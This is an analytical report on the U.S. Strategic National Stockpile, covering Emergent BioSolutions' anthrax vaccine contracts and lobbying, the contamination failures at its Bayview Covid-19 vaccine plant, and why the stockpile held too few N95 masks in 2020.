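### Where the figure of 75 million doses came from

Much of what outsiders know about the later purchases comes from The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021). Its reporters read more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 60 people with inside knowledge of the stockpile. Because the government keeps most contract details secret, several key figures come from what Emergent's executives told investors. Some of the harshest judgements come from former officials who tried and failed to cut the purchases, and they may remember the dispute in their own favour.

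Since the early 2000s, the government had aimed to stockpile 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefence adviser to President George W. Bush, told the newspaper that the figure came from a meeting in the months after the 2001 attacks. Someone there said he could not imagine an attack on more than three cities at once. The group multiplied the population of a major city by three to get about 25 million people, then allowed three doses per person. Bernard and another official said they had meant the number as a rough starting point.

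The requirement for 75 million doses lasted much longer than that. VaxGen's contract was for that number, which GAO said in 2007 rested on no objective data. In 2010 an Emergent executive, Robert Burrows, told investors that the government had committed to the same figure and already spent more than $900 million towards it. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the National Intelligence Council, told the Times that an attack on three cities affecting 25 million people was "straining credulity".

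The government also had evidence that the vaccine added little to the protection antibiotics gave. HHS regards antibiotics as the first line of defence against anthrax, and in 2006 the stockpile could supply 60-day courses for 40 million people, as Miller reported. Health officials hired a consultancy, I.E.M., to calculate what the vaccine would add. In 2007 it estimated that antibiotics given immediately after a large outdoor attack would reduce serious illness by more than 80 percent, and that vaccination would reduce it by only another 4 percent. I.E.M. updated the work through 2016 and got similar results.

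Emergent replied that the study did not reflect all the research. The estimate does depend on people getting effective antibiotics immediately. The Department of Homeland Security had listed multi-drug-resistant anthrax as a separate material threat, and a vaccine would presumably be worth more against that. This is a reason to hold some vaccine, but it does not show that 75 million doses was the right amount.

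In 2013 a team of Homeland Security and health officials finally reassessed the target and concluded that a smaller supply would still cover a range of plausible attacks. Government researchers separately found that two doses protected people almost as well as three. On that finding alone, the same 25 million people would need 50 million doses.

The sources contain no evidence that Emergent helped choose the original figure. Officials guessed it and left it unchanged for about a decade, an example of drift through a fixed rule. The company's influence matters mainly from when officials tried to change that rule.

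### What a dose cost, and what it might have cost

The Times traced the price from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to about $28 by 2010 and about $30 by 2021, a nearly sixfold rise after inflation. *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract* (Powers, 2011) supports the 2010 figure, reporting a maximum of $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses, or $27.93 each. The 1998 price is a poor baseline, however, because the company was close to collapse within a year of agreeing to it. From $11 in 2001, the price not quite tripled over two decades, without adjusting for inflation.

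That contract was worth up to $250 million a year, or 45 percent of the stockpile's average annual budget of $560 million. This is consistent with the Times's figure of more than 40 percent for 2010 to 2018. *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, put the share at more than half, which is higher than any figure in the Times investigation.

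Emergent's gross margin on the vaccine, the part of the price left after production costs, was about 75 percent over fifteen years. Ali Khan, who ran the office managing the stockpile until 2014, told the Times, "We overpaid." It is hard to tell from the margin alone whether he was right, because this was a bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer.

If production costs were a quarter of the price, a dose that sold for $28 cost about $7 to make. Emergent gained from any price above $7. The government gained from any price below what a dose was worth to it, a figure nobody has published. Between those limits, the price depended on bargaining:

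price = unit cost + s × (value to the buyer − unit cost)

Here *s* is the seller's share of the gain, between 0 and 1. If the two sides split the gain equally, the government valued a dose at $49, since the $28 price is halfway between $7 and $49. If the government valued a dose at only $35, Emergent took three quarters of the gain. The price is the same in both cases, so the margin alone cannot show that officials bargained badly.

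A second supplier, or a threat by Emergent to close its factory, changes the limits. The rows below keep the equal split and the value of $49. The rival's price of $11.70 comes from VaxGen's contract. The $150 million is an invented figure for the yearly gross profit Emergent might say it needs to keep the factory open.

| Situation | Lowest price | Highest price | Price with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
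| Emergent is the only supplier | $7.00 | $49.00 | $28.00 |
| A rival can deliver at $11.70 | $7.00 | $11.70 | $9.35 |
| Officials believe Emergent needs $150 million a year, and order 9 million doses | $23.67 | $49.00 | $36.33 |
| Officials believe Emergent needs $150 million a year, and order 6 million doses | $32.00 | $49.00 | $40.50 |

A working rival would have cut the price by two thirds, so Emergent stood to lose a lot if VaxGen succeeded. But at $9.35 a dose, 9 million doses would bring in only about $21 million a year above production costs, perhaps too little to keep even one factory going. So Emergent's claim that the market is very small is plausible, and a government that wanted two suppliers would probably have had to pay for both factories in some other way.

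The firm's threat to close gets it a higher price by raising the lowest price that officials think it can accept. The effect is larger on a small order because fewer doses have to cover the same fixed costs. In this example, 6 million doses bought under the threat cost $243 million, almost as much as 9 million at the original price ($252 million), so a buyer who reduces the order may save very little.

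The threat to close has this effect only if officials believe it. At $28 a dose, an order of 6 million doses would still have earned Emergent $126 million a year above production costs. It would have lost that money by closing, so closing would have made sense only if it saved more than that in other costs. Officials could not have known whether it would save that much without seeing the company's accounts.

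### The cuts that did not happen

The 2009 influenza pandemic exposed gaps in the stockpile, and the federal group that advises on its contents ordered a review. The reviewers concluded in 2010 that the government could not afford to spend so much of the budget on one threat, and recommended products with several uses, such as ventilators and diagnostic tests. In 2015 the stockpile's managers recommended buying less anthrax vaccine and spending the savings elsewhere.

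Emergent spent more than $4 million on lobbying that year, compared with an average of about $3 million a year since 2010. It hired half a dozen lobbyists from a firm led by a former chief of staff to Senator Lamar Alexander, who was influential on two committees overseeing the stockpile. Burrows later told an industry conference, "I don't have a marketing expense. I have lobbying expense." The Senate committee that funds the stockpile encouraged the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to consider keeping to its planned purchases. The government later bought $300 million worth of BioThrax.

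In June 2016 the CDC announced that Emergent's next contract would be for about 6 million doses a year, down from 9 million. Weeks earlier, a lobbyist had complained to Senator Roy Blunt, whose subcommittee controlled the stockpile's budget, about the CDC's contracting. According to an email in court records, Blunt asked the lobbyist for a one-page summary to take on a visit to the CDC. A spokeswoman for Blunt said he did not intervene for the company.

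Emergent's executives also called federal officials and warned that they might have to cut production and stop supplying some products. Two former officials told the Times that the company insisted it needed more sales to stay in business. The government increased its order by $100 million, using BARDA money meant for developing new products. A cut of 3 million doses a year at $28 each would have cost Emergent $84 million a year, so the extra order covered a little more than the first year's loss. The stockpile already held enough vaccine for more than 10 million people.

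Richard Hatchett, a health official who was on the calls, said he had doubts about diverting the money. But with one seller and one buyer, he told the Times, "the customer needs the partner to survive". By December the government had arranged follow-on purchases worth up to $1.1 billion (Fitzhugh 2016, *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B for Emergent Biosolutions' anthrax vaccine*).

A year after the $100 million order, Emergent paid about $200 million in cash, plus other commitments, for a smallpox vaccine from Sanofi and an anthrax treatment from GlaxoSmithKline. Rick Bright, another official on the calls, said he and his colleagues felt used. Emergent denied that the acquisitions showed its finances had been better than it claimed. Even a company with cash can have reason to close a product line that loses money, but this line had a margin of about 75 percent, so Emergent probably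 had no such reason.

### Robert Kadlec

Hauer had left HHS and gone to work for Emergent. Robert Kadlec, an Air Force physician who had advised President Bush on biodefence, was a consultant to Emergent before he became head of ASPR in 2017. Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published the terms of his consultancy in *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Emergent agreed to pay him $120,000 a year for three years from February 2012, and the staff put his total fees at at least $360,000. He was to advise on biodefence abroad, including contacts with senior officials in Saudi Arabia. Kadlec told the Times that he had received several thousand dollars a month in 2013 and 2014, but the agreement provided for $10,000 a month over three years.

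In office, Kadlec took more control over purchasing and reduced the authority of the advisory group that had wanted to buy less BioThrax. He also supported the stockpile's 2018 transfer from the CDC to his own office. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, said the move was almost explicitly meant to give lobbyists more say. Kadlec said he was streamlining a cumbersome bureaucracy.

Kadlec's largest decision on anthrax came in July 2019. Three companies had candidates to replace BioThrax, and early research suggested that all three worked in two doses. Emergent's candidate, AV7909, was BioThrax with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. The other two companies used newer technology and promised lower costs. Kadlec chose AV7909 before the FDA had licensed it, with a first order of $261 million, and HHS stopped funding the other two. That September, HHS also awarded Emergent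 a ten-year smallpox vaccine contract worth $2 billion.

Kadlec argued in his defence that AV7909 was further along than the others, and that moving from three doses to two would free a third of the money. His point about progress is reasonable, since VaxGen's failure was a good argument for buying a product close to completion. The saving is less convincing because it assumes that the price per dose did not rise. Government researchers had also already found that two doses of BioThrax did almost as well as three, so HHS might have saved the same third by asking the FDA to approve a shorter course of the vaccine it already had.

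There is no evidence that the consulting fees changed Kadlec's decisions. Anthrax vaccine had taken more than 40 percent of the budget for years before he arrived, and colleagues said he was already preoccupied with anthrax. He also complained about the vaccine's cost, telling the Times after he left office, "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s." Hospitals lacked those masks in 2020. He said the White House had refused his request for more money for masks, but he was unwilling to buy less anthrax vaccine to pay for them.

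### Emergent's reply

Nina DeLorenzo, an Emergent spokeswoman, defended the price by saying the vaccine and its factory had needed large, overdue investments when the company bought them. She said the commercial market was too small to support production without government guarantees, and almost nobody else had been willing to invest. She wanted the federal government to spend more on every threat rather than choose between them.

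Public money paid for some of that investment. The government gave Emergent more than $100 million to expand its Michigan factory, and almost $500 million for research and development in the five years to 2021. But Emergent accepted a risk that large drug companies had declined, and it kept a licensed vaccine in production when there would otherwise have been none.

DeLorenzo also pointed out that none of the firms that tried to make a newer anthrax vaccine had succeeded. This was true in 2021, but Emergent had some influence on the outcome. In 2008 it bought VaxGen's unfinished vaccine, for $2 million by Stone's account. It then collected about $85 million in federal research money for that vaccine, even though its finance chief told investors the work amounted to "throwing away money". Emergent shelved the vaccine after the funding ended in 2016. The remaining rivals lost their federal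 funding in 2019.

In April 2025, South Korea approved the world's first recombinant anthrax vaccine, BioWorld reported. The approval shows that the kind of vaccine VaxGen attempted is possible, but it came more than twenty years after VaxGen's contract, so it does not show that VaxGen was close to succeeding.

### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test starts with an account of the public interest, which the government's own advisers had provided by 2015. The 2010 review, the 2013 reassessment and the stockpile managers all favoured buying less anthrax vaccine or spreading the money more widely. However, outsiders cannot check the 2013 analysis, because the Times's account of it relies on two participants.

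| Decision | Did it depart from the advice? | What Emergent did | Does that explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million-dose target, after 2001 | No; there was no analysis to depart from | No known role | No |
| VaxGen's cancellation, 2006 | Doubtful; the vaccine was unstable | Paid 52 lobbyists | Mostly not |
| $300 million purchase, 2015 | Yes | Spent over $4 million on lobbying | Probably in part |
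| Extra $100 million order, 2016 | Yes | Warned that it might not survive | Yes, according to officials involved |
| Choice of AV7909, 2019 | Disputed | Lobbied; had earlier paid Kadlec | Not shown |

The 2016 order meets all three parts of the test. The CDC had announced a smaller contract, the company objected, and the government found more money. People who took part in the decision say the company's warning was the reason. The 2015 purchase probably meets them too, but the senators had reasons of their own. The anthrax letters had reached Senate offices, and Nicole Lurie, who ran HHS's preparedness office under President Obama, recalled that cutting the vaccine left Democrats open to being called soft on terrorism. Emergent's executives understood and used this existing fear.

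The policy was captured if two episodes in two years count as "repeatedly." The capture was weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the country was better off with a licensed anthrax vaccine than without one, even if it bought too much of it and perhaps paid too much.

The company's influence also depended on the lack of another supplier. In both 1999 and 2016, officials gave in to the argument that the only maker might fail, and in 1999 the company had not yet hired its many lobbyists. Limits on lobbying would have helped in 2015, but Hatchett would still have had no one else to buy from in 2016.

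### Emergent's business since 2021

In 2020 the government spent more than $370 million on Emergent's anthrax vaccines, a record. After the Times investigation, the White House called off a presidential visit to one of the company's plants and announced an audit of the stockpile (Buntz, 2021, *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*). The government kept buying, and BARDA awarded Emergent nearly $400 million for 18 months of anthrax vaccine even after the company's failures in making Covid-19 vaccines (Endpoints News, *Emergent lands another big money contract from BARDA for anthrax*).

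The company has shrunk since then. Its revenue was over $1.5 billion in 2020. Emergent BioSolutions (2026) reported $1.04 billion for 2024 and $743 million for 2025, and in November 2026 it forecast $600 million to $645 million for 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Emergent BioSolutions* (2026). It lost $206 million in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of a $191 million write-down in the second quarter. The company blamed its troubles mainly on naloxone, the overdose treatment it sells as Narcan, and began restructuring in August.

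Emergent BioSolutions' recent anthrax vaccine orders are much smaller than the $250 million a year of the 2011 contract. HHS added $30 million in 2025 and about $24 million in 2026 to its contract for CYFENDUS, the name under which Emergent now sells AV7909. The military ordered up to $21.5 million of BioThrax for 2026. Emergent cautioned that sales depend on when the government exercises its yearly purchase options. Its anthrax revenue rose from $1.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $25.1 million in the third quarter of 2026.

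The government now relies on Emergent for more products than it did when it paid the extra $100 million. Emergent sells the smallpox vaccine it bought from Sanofi. It has also taken over four of the five products that BioShield had under contract before completion in June 2007, counting the VaxGen vaccine it shelved. The government added $64.5 million to its botulism antitoxin contract in the second quarter of 2026 and took delivery of $52.7 million of smallpox vaccine. If Emergent warned again that it might not survive, officials would have more reason to believe it than they did in 2016.

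In July 2026 Emergent BioSolutions argued for "warm base" manufacturing, in which the government pays to keep a factory ready between emergencies, and noted that Congress had already directed BARDA and the FDA to set up such capacity. The cost of keeping a sole supplier open would then be a separate budget item, and officials would not have to cover it by ordering extra doses.

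## What happened when the government relied on the same company for Covid-19 vaccines?

The government had already tried paying Emergent to keep a Baltimore factory, known as Bayview, ready between emergencies. In 2020 Bayview became the main American plant for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccines. By early April 2021 it had made about 150 million doses, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Bet Big on Covid Vaccine Manufacturer Even as Problems Mounted*. Americans could not use any of them because regulators had not yet certified the plant.

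### A reserve of idle factories

In 2009 a new influenza virus spread widely in the United States before most people could get a vaccine. Only one company made the vaccine solely in American factories (HHS, 2012). In response, HHS awarded about $400 million to set up three manufacturing centres, led by Emergent, the drug company Novartis and the Texas A&M University System. Emergent's share was $163.2 million over eight years. According to HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012), the centres would normally help smaller firms develop and make countermeasures, but in a pandemic each would switch to influenza vaccine and deliver at least 50 million doses within four months.

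BARDA, which ran the programme, counted on the ordinary work to keep staff practised and equipment tested, but the centres got little of it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that BARDA gave the centres only six orders before the pandemic, worth $33 million in total. A joint review by BARDA and the Defense Department in 2018 found that two centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. Drug developers hesitated to book space because the government might push them out in an emergency and the centres had no record of making FDA-approved countermeasures.

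Officials from BARDA and one of the centres told GAO that keeping a plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA was spending about $4 million a year on orders for all three centres. It asked for more money, but HHS did not include the request in its budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2020. BARDA also avoided declaring any centre ready to serve developers, because it would then have owed that centre regular fees.

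Emergent's one real test was to show by June 2020 that it could rapidly produce 50 million doses of influenza vaccine, by working with a developer and seeking FDA approval. The developer's vaccine failed in trials and Emergent found no replacement. According to a June 2019 government document obtained by the Times, the company had no "candidate, strategy or plan" for meeting the requirement. When the deadline passed, the government extended it. BARDA later said that Emergent's Covid-19 work was meeting the intent of the original contract.

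### The contract of May 2020

On 24 May 2020 HHS awarded Emergent $628 million to expand and reserve its factories for Covid-19 vaccines. Later changes raised the total to $650.8 million, according to a 2021 memo from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Of this, $542.5 million reserved space at Bayview and two other Maryland plants that would package the vaccine. The rest paid for expansion and equipment.

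The reservation fee was about $27 million a month. Emergent set it by estimating how many batches it could produce and the price of each. If the government used the space, the fee counted towards the cost of manufacturing. If it did not, it lost that month's capacity and Emergent kept the money. The company's finance chief told investors in July 2020 that there were "minimal costs" attached to the reservation. By 12 May 2021 HHS had paid $271 million, about ten months' worth. Emergent also signed contracts with Johnson & Johnson for $482 million and with AstraZeneca for $174 million to make their vaccines.

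By the officials' estimates, keeping one plant ready for the eight years before the pandemic would have cost $240 million to $480 million. That is less than HHS agreed to pay to reserve space for 20 months. The comparison is rough, because the fee covered three plants and kept other customers out of them, but it suggests that HHS saved little by leaving Bayview idle.

HHS had also agreed to pay Emergent on terms that left most of the risk of failure with the government, whereas its earlier contract with VaxGen had left almost all of that risk with the company.

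### The warnings

HHS had two reports of serious problems at Bayview before it signed, and more followed within weeks. The source for most of these reports is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which published the underlying emails and audits.

| Date in 2020 | Who examined the plant | Finding |
|---|---|---|
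| 1 April | BARDA | "Substantial evidence" that the plant broke manufacturing rules |
| April | FDA | Untrained staff; poor separation of areas to prevent mix-ups |
| 24 May | | HHS awards the contract |
| 9–18 June | Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary | No formal strategy for controlling contamination; deficient disinfection; mould |
| 11 June | FDA | Emergent's response to the April inspection was deficient; the plant was not ready for commercial production |
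| 17 June | Carlo de Notaristefani, Operation Warp Speed's lead manufacturing adviser | "Significant" risks in staffing and compliance |
| June–July | BARDA | Three critical faults, including poor control of microbes |
| September | FDA | Still not complying with manufacturing rules |

Operation Warp Speed was the partnership between HHS and the Defense Department to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. In his report, de Notaristefani attributed part of the trouble to Bayview's focus on research and development for more than eight years. Most of the auditors in 2020 worked from documents and video tours, and a former company official told the Times that Emergent's workers controlled the camera angles, so the audits may have missed some faults.

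Emergent's managers knew about the problems too. After the FDA's June message, Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, told a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and that he had been warning senior executives for a few years. A month later he assured AstraZeneca that the company was confident in Bayview's quality systems. On 23 July HHS agreed to pay up to $30 million more for additional space, but later reduced the amount. Commercial production began in late July. In August ASPR, still under Kadlec, determined that Emergent had the experience to manufacture on a commercial scale.

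### The contamination and the halt

Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination in October and November 2020. AstraZeneca sent its own specialists, who found that poor cleaning was part of the cause. In December, microbes and an equipment failure ruined enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for about 30 million doses.

Emergent's Bayview plant then became notorious for an accident involving the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Both use a harmless virus to prompt cells to make a protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. On 5 March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found a problem in a batch of its vaccine big enough for up to 15 million doses, and further tests detected a virus that was not part of its process. Emergent's investigation concluded that the batch had most probably come into contact with waste leaving the area where workers made AstraZeneca's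 vaccine.

Emergent told HHS about the problem in late March, roughly nine days after learning of it from Johnson & Johnson. In early April the Biden administration put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant and stopped production of AstraZeneca's vaccine there. On 16 April the FDA asked Emergent to stop making new material. HHS withheld $18.5 million of the monthly fee, although the contract still required it to pay for reserved space.

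The subcommittee also found that employees removed yellow "hold" tags from two containers about an hour before an FDA tour in February. The tags marked a possible quality problem, and employees put them back that evening. An outside consultant to Emergent wrote that the purpose, as the consultant understood it, was to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

### What "nearly 400 million doses" means

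The subcommittee's 2022 report says that Emergent's failures led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. The total has four parts:

| What was lost | Doses |
|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson batches stopped or rejected before the halt | 195 million |
| AstraZeneca batches stopped or rejected before the halt | 45.6 million |
| AstraZeneca doses that expired in quarantine | about 60 million |
| Johnson & Johnson batches stopped or rejected after production resumed | about 90 million |
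| Total | about 390 million |

Few of these were finished doses in vials. The staff counted batches of the vaccine's active ingredient, including some that Emergent abandoned partway, and converted them into the doses they might have yielded. A Johnson & Johnson batch counts as roughly 15 million doses and an AstraZeneca batch as 2.4 million. The batch with the wrong virus therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the total.

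Some losses had causes other than contamination. The AstraZeneca figure appears to include four batches, about 10 million doses, that Emergent stopped to make time for changes to the plant. Some of the expired doses contained rejected ingredient, so the total may count a few doses twice. Even so, the failure rate was very high. Thirteen of the 24 Johnson & Johnson batches failed before the halt. Of the 15 that Emergent made after August 2021, six had failed by March 2022 and the other nine were still awaiting clearance.

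Democratic majority staff wrote both the 2021 memo and the 2022 report, examining a contract that a Republican administration had signed. The dose counts come from the drug companies' letters, so they are less open to partisan slant than the headlines. It is harder to establish how much the government paid. The report says Emergent received $330 million before HHS ended the contract in November 2021, and that ending it saved taxpayers $320 million. GAO puts spending on the order at $506.4 million, which would reduce the saving to about $145 million. The two accounts of how the contract ended also differ in emphasis, with the report stressing Emergent's failure to meet quality standards and GAO describing a mutual agreement. Gary Disbrow, BARDA's director, told the subcommittee's staff that HHS could have terminated for default but wanted to avoid a long legal fight.

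### Why the warnings changed so little

Novartis's former centre left the programme in 2018, and of the two that remained, only Emergent's could make vaccines of this type. "There weren't a lot of alternatives," Kadlec told the Times, adding that officials had even looked at factories for veterinary vaccines. HHS also argued that it had to act quickly because other developers wanted to reserve Bayview. The 2012 contract weakens this argument because it allowed HHS to give its own orders priority, though HHS would still have had to pay for them.

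Bayview is therefore a clear case of depending on a contractor for supply. Dependence on the contractor's expertise explains less, because BARDA's own reviewers had identified the problems before the award. However, BARDA officials told GAO that a plant is difficult to judge when it isn't making a product, and their checks were more limited while the centres had no orders. The influenza test would have given them a production run to inspect, probably with time to find another plant if it went badly.

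The payment terms made matters worse. The contract required Emergent to keep Bayview ready to manufacture under FDA rules, but HHS began withholding money only after the cross-contamination, a year after inspectors first found the plant deficient. Emergent's profits rose, and in February 2021 its board gave Kirk a special $100,000 bonus, on top of his regular one, for expanding the contract manufacturing business.

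Emergent's lobbying and Kadlec's past consulting for the company explain little here, because HHS would have found only one suitable plant even without them. Lack of money explains more. Texas A&M's centre also had problems, and GAO reported that none of the centres could reliably make vaccine for the national population. The Texas A&M centre nonetheless calls the decision to set it up an important success. But idleness does not excuse all the problems at Bayview, since Emergent had received about $32 million of the $33 million in earlier orders. In February 2020 auditors for Soligenix, a company whose experimental vaccine Emergent had failed to test properly, described a culture in which workers regularly ignored written instructions without consequences. Soligenix was seeking damages, and Emergent denied negligence.

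### The defence of the gamble

Emergent told the FDA in April 2021 that the "sudden scale-up" to two vaccines had strained its equipment, as Bayview "operated at full capacity for the first time". Its chief executive, Robert Kramer, apologised at a House hearing that May. The company's spokesman said the government's money had let it buy equipment and hire staff to make a billion doses a year, and he rejected the suggestion that its quality systems did not work. Those systems failed repeatedly, but tests caught the cross-contaminated batch before it went any further.

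Officials admitted some mistakes. Kadlec said he had known the award was risky, and that the government had not regularly tested what its reserved centres could do. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, told House staff "shame on us" for assuming Emergent's manufacturing experience would be enough.

The gamble looks better when judged by what the plant eventually produced. The FDA released about 180 million doses' worth from Bayview's first nine months of production. Even by GAO's higher figure for payments, the government paid less than $3 per dose, in addition to what the drug companies paid. In May 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work or how many doses the country would need, and leaving the plant unreserved could have cost far more. It is harder to defend HHS's having only one plant to rely on after eight years of preparing for such an emergency.

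### Several contractors at once

Operation Warp Speed relied on contractors for every vaccine, and it succeeded. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that the program chose candidates that used different technologies so that a problem with one approach would not stop the whole effort. Of the six candidates GAO counted in *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), three became available, and distribution of the first two began in December 2020. When Bayview stopped production, the administration still expected to have enough vaccine by the end of May 2021 for as many as 240 million of the country's 260 million adults. The Johnson & Johnson doses already in use had come from another factory.

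This suggests that the damage at Bayview came from depending on a single contractor, rather than from using contractors at all. Warp Speed backed six vaccines, but two of them had the same main American factory, so one plant's failure held up both. Sharing a factory also made the cross-contamination possible, because the two viruses were in the same building.

Warp Speed's approach was expensive, however. Federal departments committed $8.9 billion to vaccines through one flexible type of agreement alone, compared with the $400 million that BARDA spent setting up the three centres. Companies could also expect the government to buy large quantities of any successful Covid-19 vaccine. An agency would find it much harder to secure several suppliers for a product that may never be needed, so Warp Speed is better evidence for the value of having alternatives than for how to pay for them between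 emergencies.

### The plant and the programme afterwards

Emergent resumed production at Bayview in August 2021 and stopped again in February 2022 to clean and modify the plant, while Johnson & Johnson reassessed demand for its vaccine. In May 2022, Emergent still planned to restart by August. HHS announced that year that it was ending the programme of reserved centres.

Its successor is a consortium called BioMaP, which BARDA hopes will include larger manufacturers. Their commercial work would keep staff in practice, so the government would pay less to keep the companies ready. BARDA aims to produce enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Industry representatives replied that they could not afford to leave production lines empty without steady funding. Officials at one of the old centres warned that, without regular orders, the consortium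 would exist mainly on paper. The president's budget request for fiscal 2023 contained no money specifically for BioMaP.

GAO recommended in 2023 that BARDA plan for these risks systematically, and HHS agreed. According to GAO, BARDA supplied a risk-management document in September 2025 and evidence of a risk-tracking tool in May 2026, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented. Such a tool can help managers track known problems, but finding out whether a factory can switch to a new vaccine in time still requires a trial run, like the one Emergent never completed.

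## Why did the stockpile lack the masks it had been advised to buy?

In December 2019, weeks before Covid-19 reached the United States, the stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2017) had cited an estimate that health workers would need between 1.7 billion and 3.5 billion of them in a severe influenza pandemic. Greg Burel, who ran the stockpile, was a co-author, so its managers knew how small the reserve was. They had also been advised for ten years to rebuild it.

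### From 104 million masks to 12 million

The stockpile bought 104 million N95s in 2006 with emergency influenza money, on top of its annual budget. During the H1N1 pandemic of 2009, hospitals ordered far more masks than they needed. Some ordered from several sellers at once, hoping to get part of each order, and the backlog grew to two or three years. The stockpile sent out 75 percent of its N95s, about 78 million by Patel and colleagues' figures, though the Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* (2020) gives 85 million.

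Calls to refill the reserve began straight away. The mask makers' trade association asked for "immediate action" in mid-2009. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, which had no commercial interest in mask sales, recommended the same thing in 2010. The federal review of that year advised against spending so much of the budget on one threat, and also favoured reusable respirators.

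In 2015 a team of experts proposed buying tens of millions of N95s to last until American factories could raise production. The government approved the plan, but former officials told The New York Times that the masks were to be bought with whatever money remained after higher-priority purchases, and that none ever remained. In 2016 American Medical Depot offered the stockpile a reusable mask, and officials were interested but said they had no money. The government ordered 10 million of the company's masks in April 2020, but the deal had collapsed by summer.

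A 2022 GAO audit found that HHS made no purchase over $1 million of protective equipment for the stockpile between fiscal 2015 and 2019. Most of the remaining equipment dated from the 2009 pandemic, about ten years earlier, and most respirators have a shelf life of five years. Kadlec told a Senate committee in early March 2020 that the stockpile had 35 million N95s. Health officials corrected the figure to about 12 million, plus 5 million that had expired.

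| Date | N95 respirators |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 104 million bought |
| 2009–2010 | 78 to 85 million sent out |
| December 2019 | 12.6 million in stock |
| March 2020 | About 12 million sent out |
| February 2022 | 626 million in stock |

The stockpile distributed its supplies fairly well in 2020, but it had very little to ship. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS inspector general, found that the stockpile shipped 90 percent of its pandemic supplies in three rounds between 11 and 24 March. The United States normally produced about 1.5 billion N95s a year, or 4 million a day, so the stockpile's 12 million equalled three days' output. Hospitals ended up buying masks and other protective equipment from paint stores, car body shops and beauty salons.

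The full 104 million would have equalled about 25 days' output and met 6 percent of the lower estimate of need. So the 2015 plan could have eased the first weeks of the shortage, as intended, but not prevented it.

### Who chose the purchases

The stockpile's managers took recommendations on what to buy from the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), a group that HHS set up in 2006 and ASPR leads. Its members come from the CDC, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health, the intelligence community and several other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security.

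Until 2017 PHEMCE reviewed the stockpile every year. Expert teams, most of which covered a single threat, scored every product on five criteria: how critical it was, how many threats it worked against, how well it performed, how cheaply the stockpile could maintain it and how easily responders could use it. PHEMCE's leaders then recommended quantities. Stockpile staff turned these into a spending plan, which became a budget request after senior HHS officials made trade-offs. If Congress provided less than HHS had asked for, staff trimmed the plan again.

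The process from review to purchase took about three years. The 2016 review examined the stock as of March 2016, came out in May 2017 and guided purchases for fiscal 2019.

Masks work against many diseases, so they should score well on at least one of the criteria. But PHEMCE also considered whether a product was normally on sale, and the stockpile tended to buy less of anything that was. Burel told a Senate committee in June 2020 that, without more money, PHEMCE had recommended against buying items such as masks so that the stockpile could concentrate on products that nobody could get quickly in an emergency.

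That policy makes sense when an emergency strikes one city, because suppliers can send masks there from elsewhere. In a pandemic, every hospital wants the same masks in the same weeks. Officials had seen this in 2009 and again during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. The United States treated only a handful of Ebola patients, but manufacturers reported orders for protective equipment at 10 to 200 times the normal level. In August 2019 HHS ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new influenza virus and showed that foreign governments would keep protective equipment for their own citizens. ASPR issued its report in January 2020, the month of the first American Covid-19 cases.

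### What it costs to keep a stockpile full

Staff committed much of the stockpile's budget before anyone discussed new products. They first set aside money for fixed costs such as storage, security and salaries, which in recent years have taken about a third of spending. Then they had to replace stock that was about to expire.

A stockpile that wants to keep a fixed number of doses has to go on buying them for ever. If the doses are spread evenly by age, the sum is simple:

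yearly cost = target number of doses × price per dose ÷ shelf life in years

The target for anthrax vaccine was 75 million doses, at about $28 each. GAO gives the shelf life as four years, so 18.75 million doses would expire each year, and replacing them would cost $525 million. The stockpile's entire budget averaged $560 million a year between 2010 and 2018. If a third went on fixed costs, about $370 million was left for all products, which was too little to maintain the vaccine target even if the government had bought nothing else.

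The stockpile never came close to buying enough doses to meet its target. The 2011 contract with Emergent provided about 9 million doses a year, at up to $250 million a year. With a four-year shelf life, that sustains a stock of about 36 million doses, just under half the target. This is consistent with the stock reported in 2016, which was enough to give more than 10 million people three doses each. Stability tests can sometimes extend an expiry date, and a five-year shelf life would cut the cost of maintaining the full target to $420 million a year.

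The same calculation applies to masks. The $1 price in the table is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, and the figures exclude storage, which costs more for bulky goods.

| Stock to maintain | Price each | Shelf life | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine | $28 | 4 years | $525 million |
| 36 million doses of anthrax vaccine | $28 | 4 years | $252 million |
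| 104 million N95s | $1 | 5 years | $21 million |
| 300 million N95s | $1 | 5 years | $60 million |
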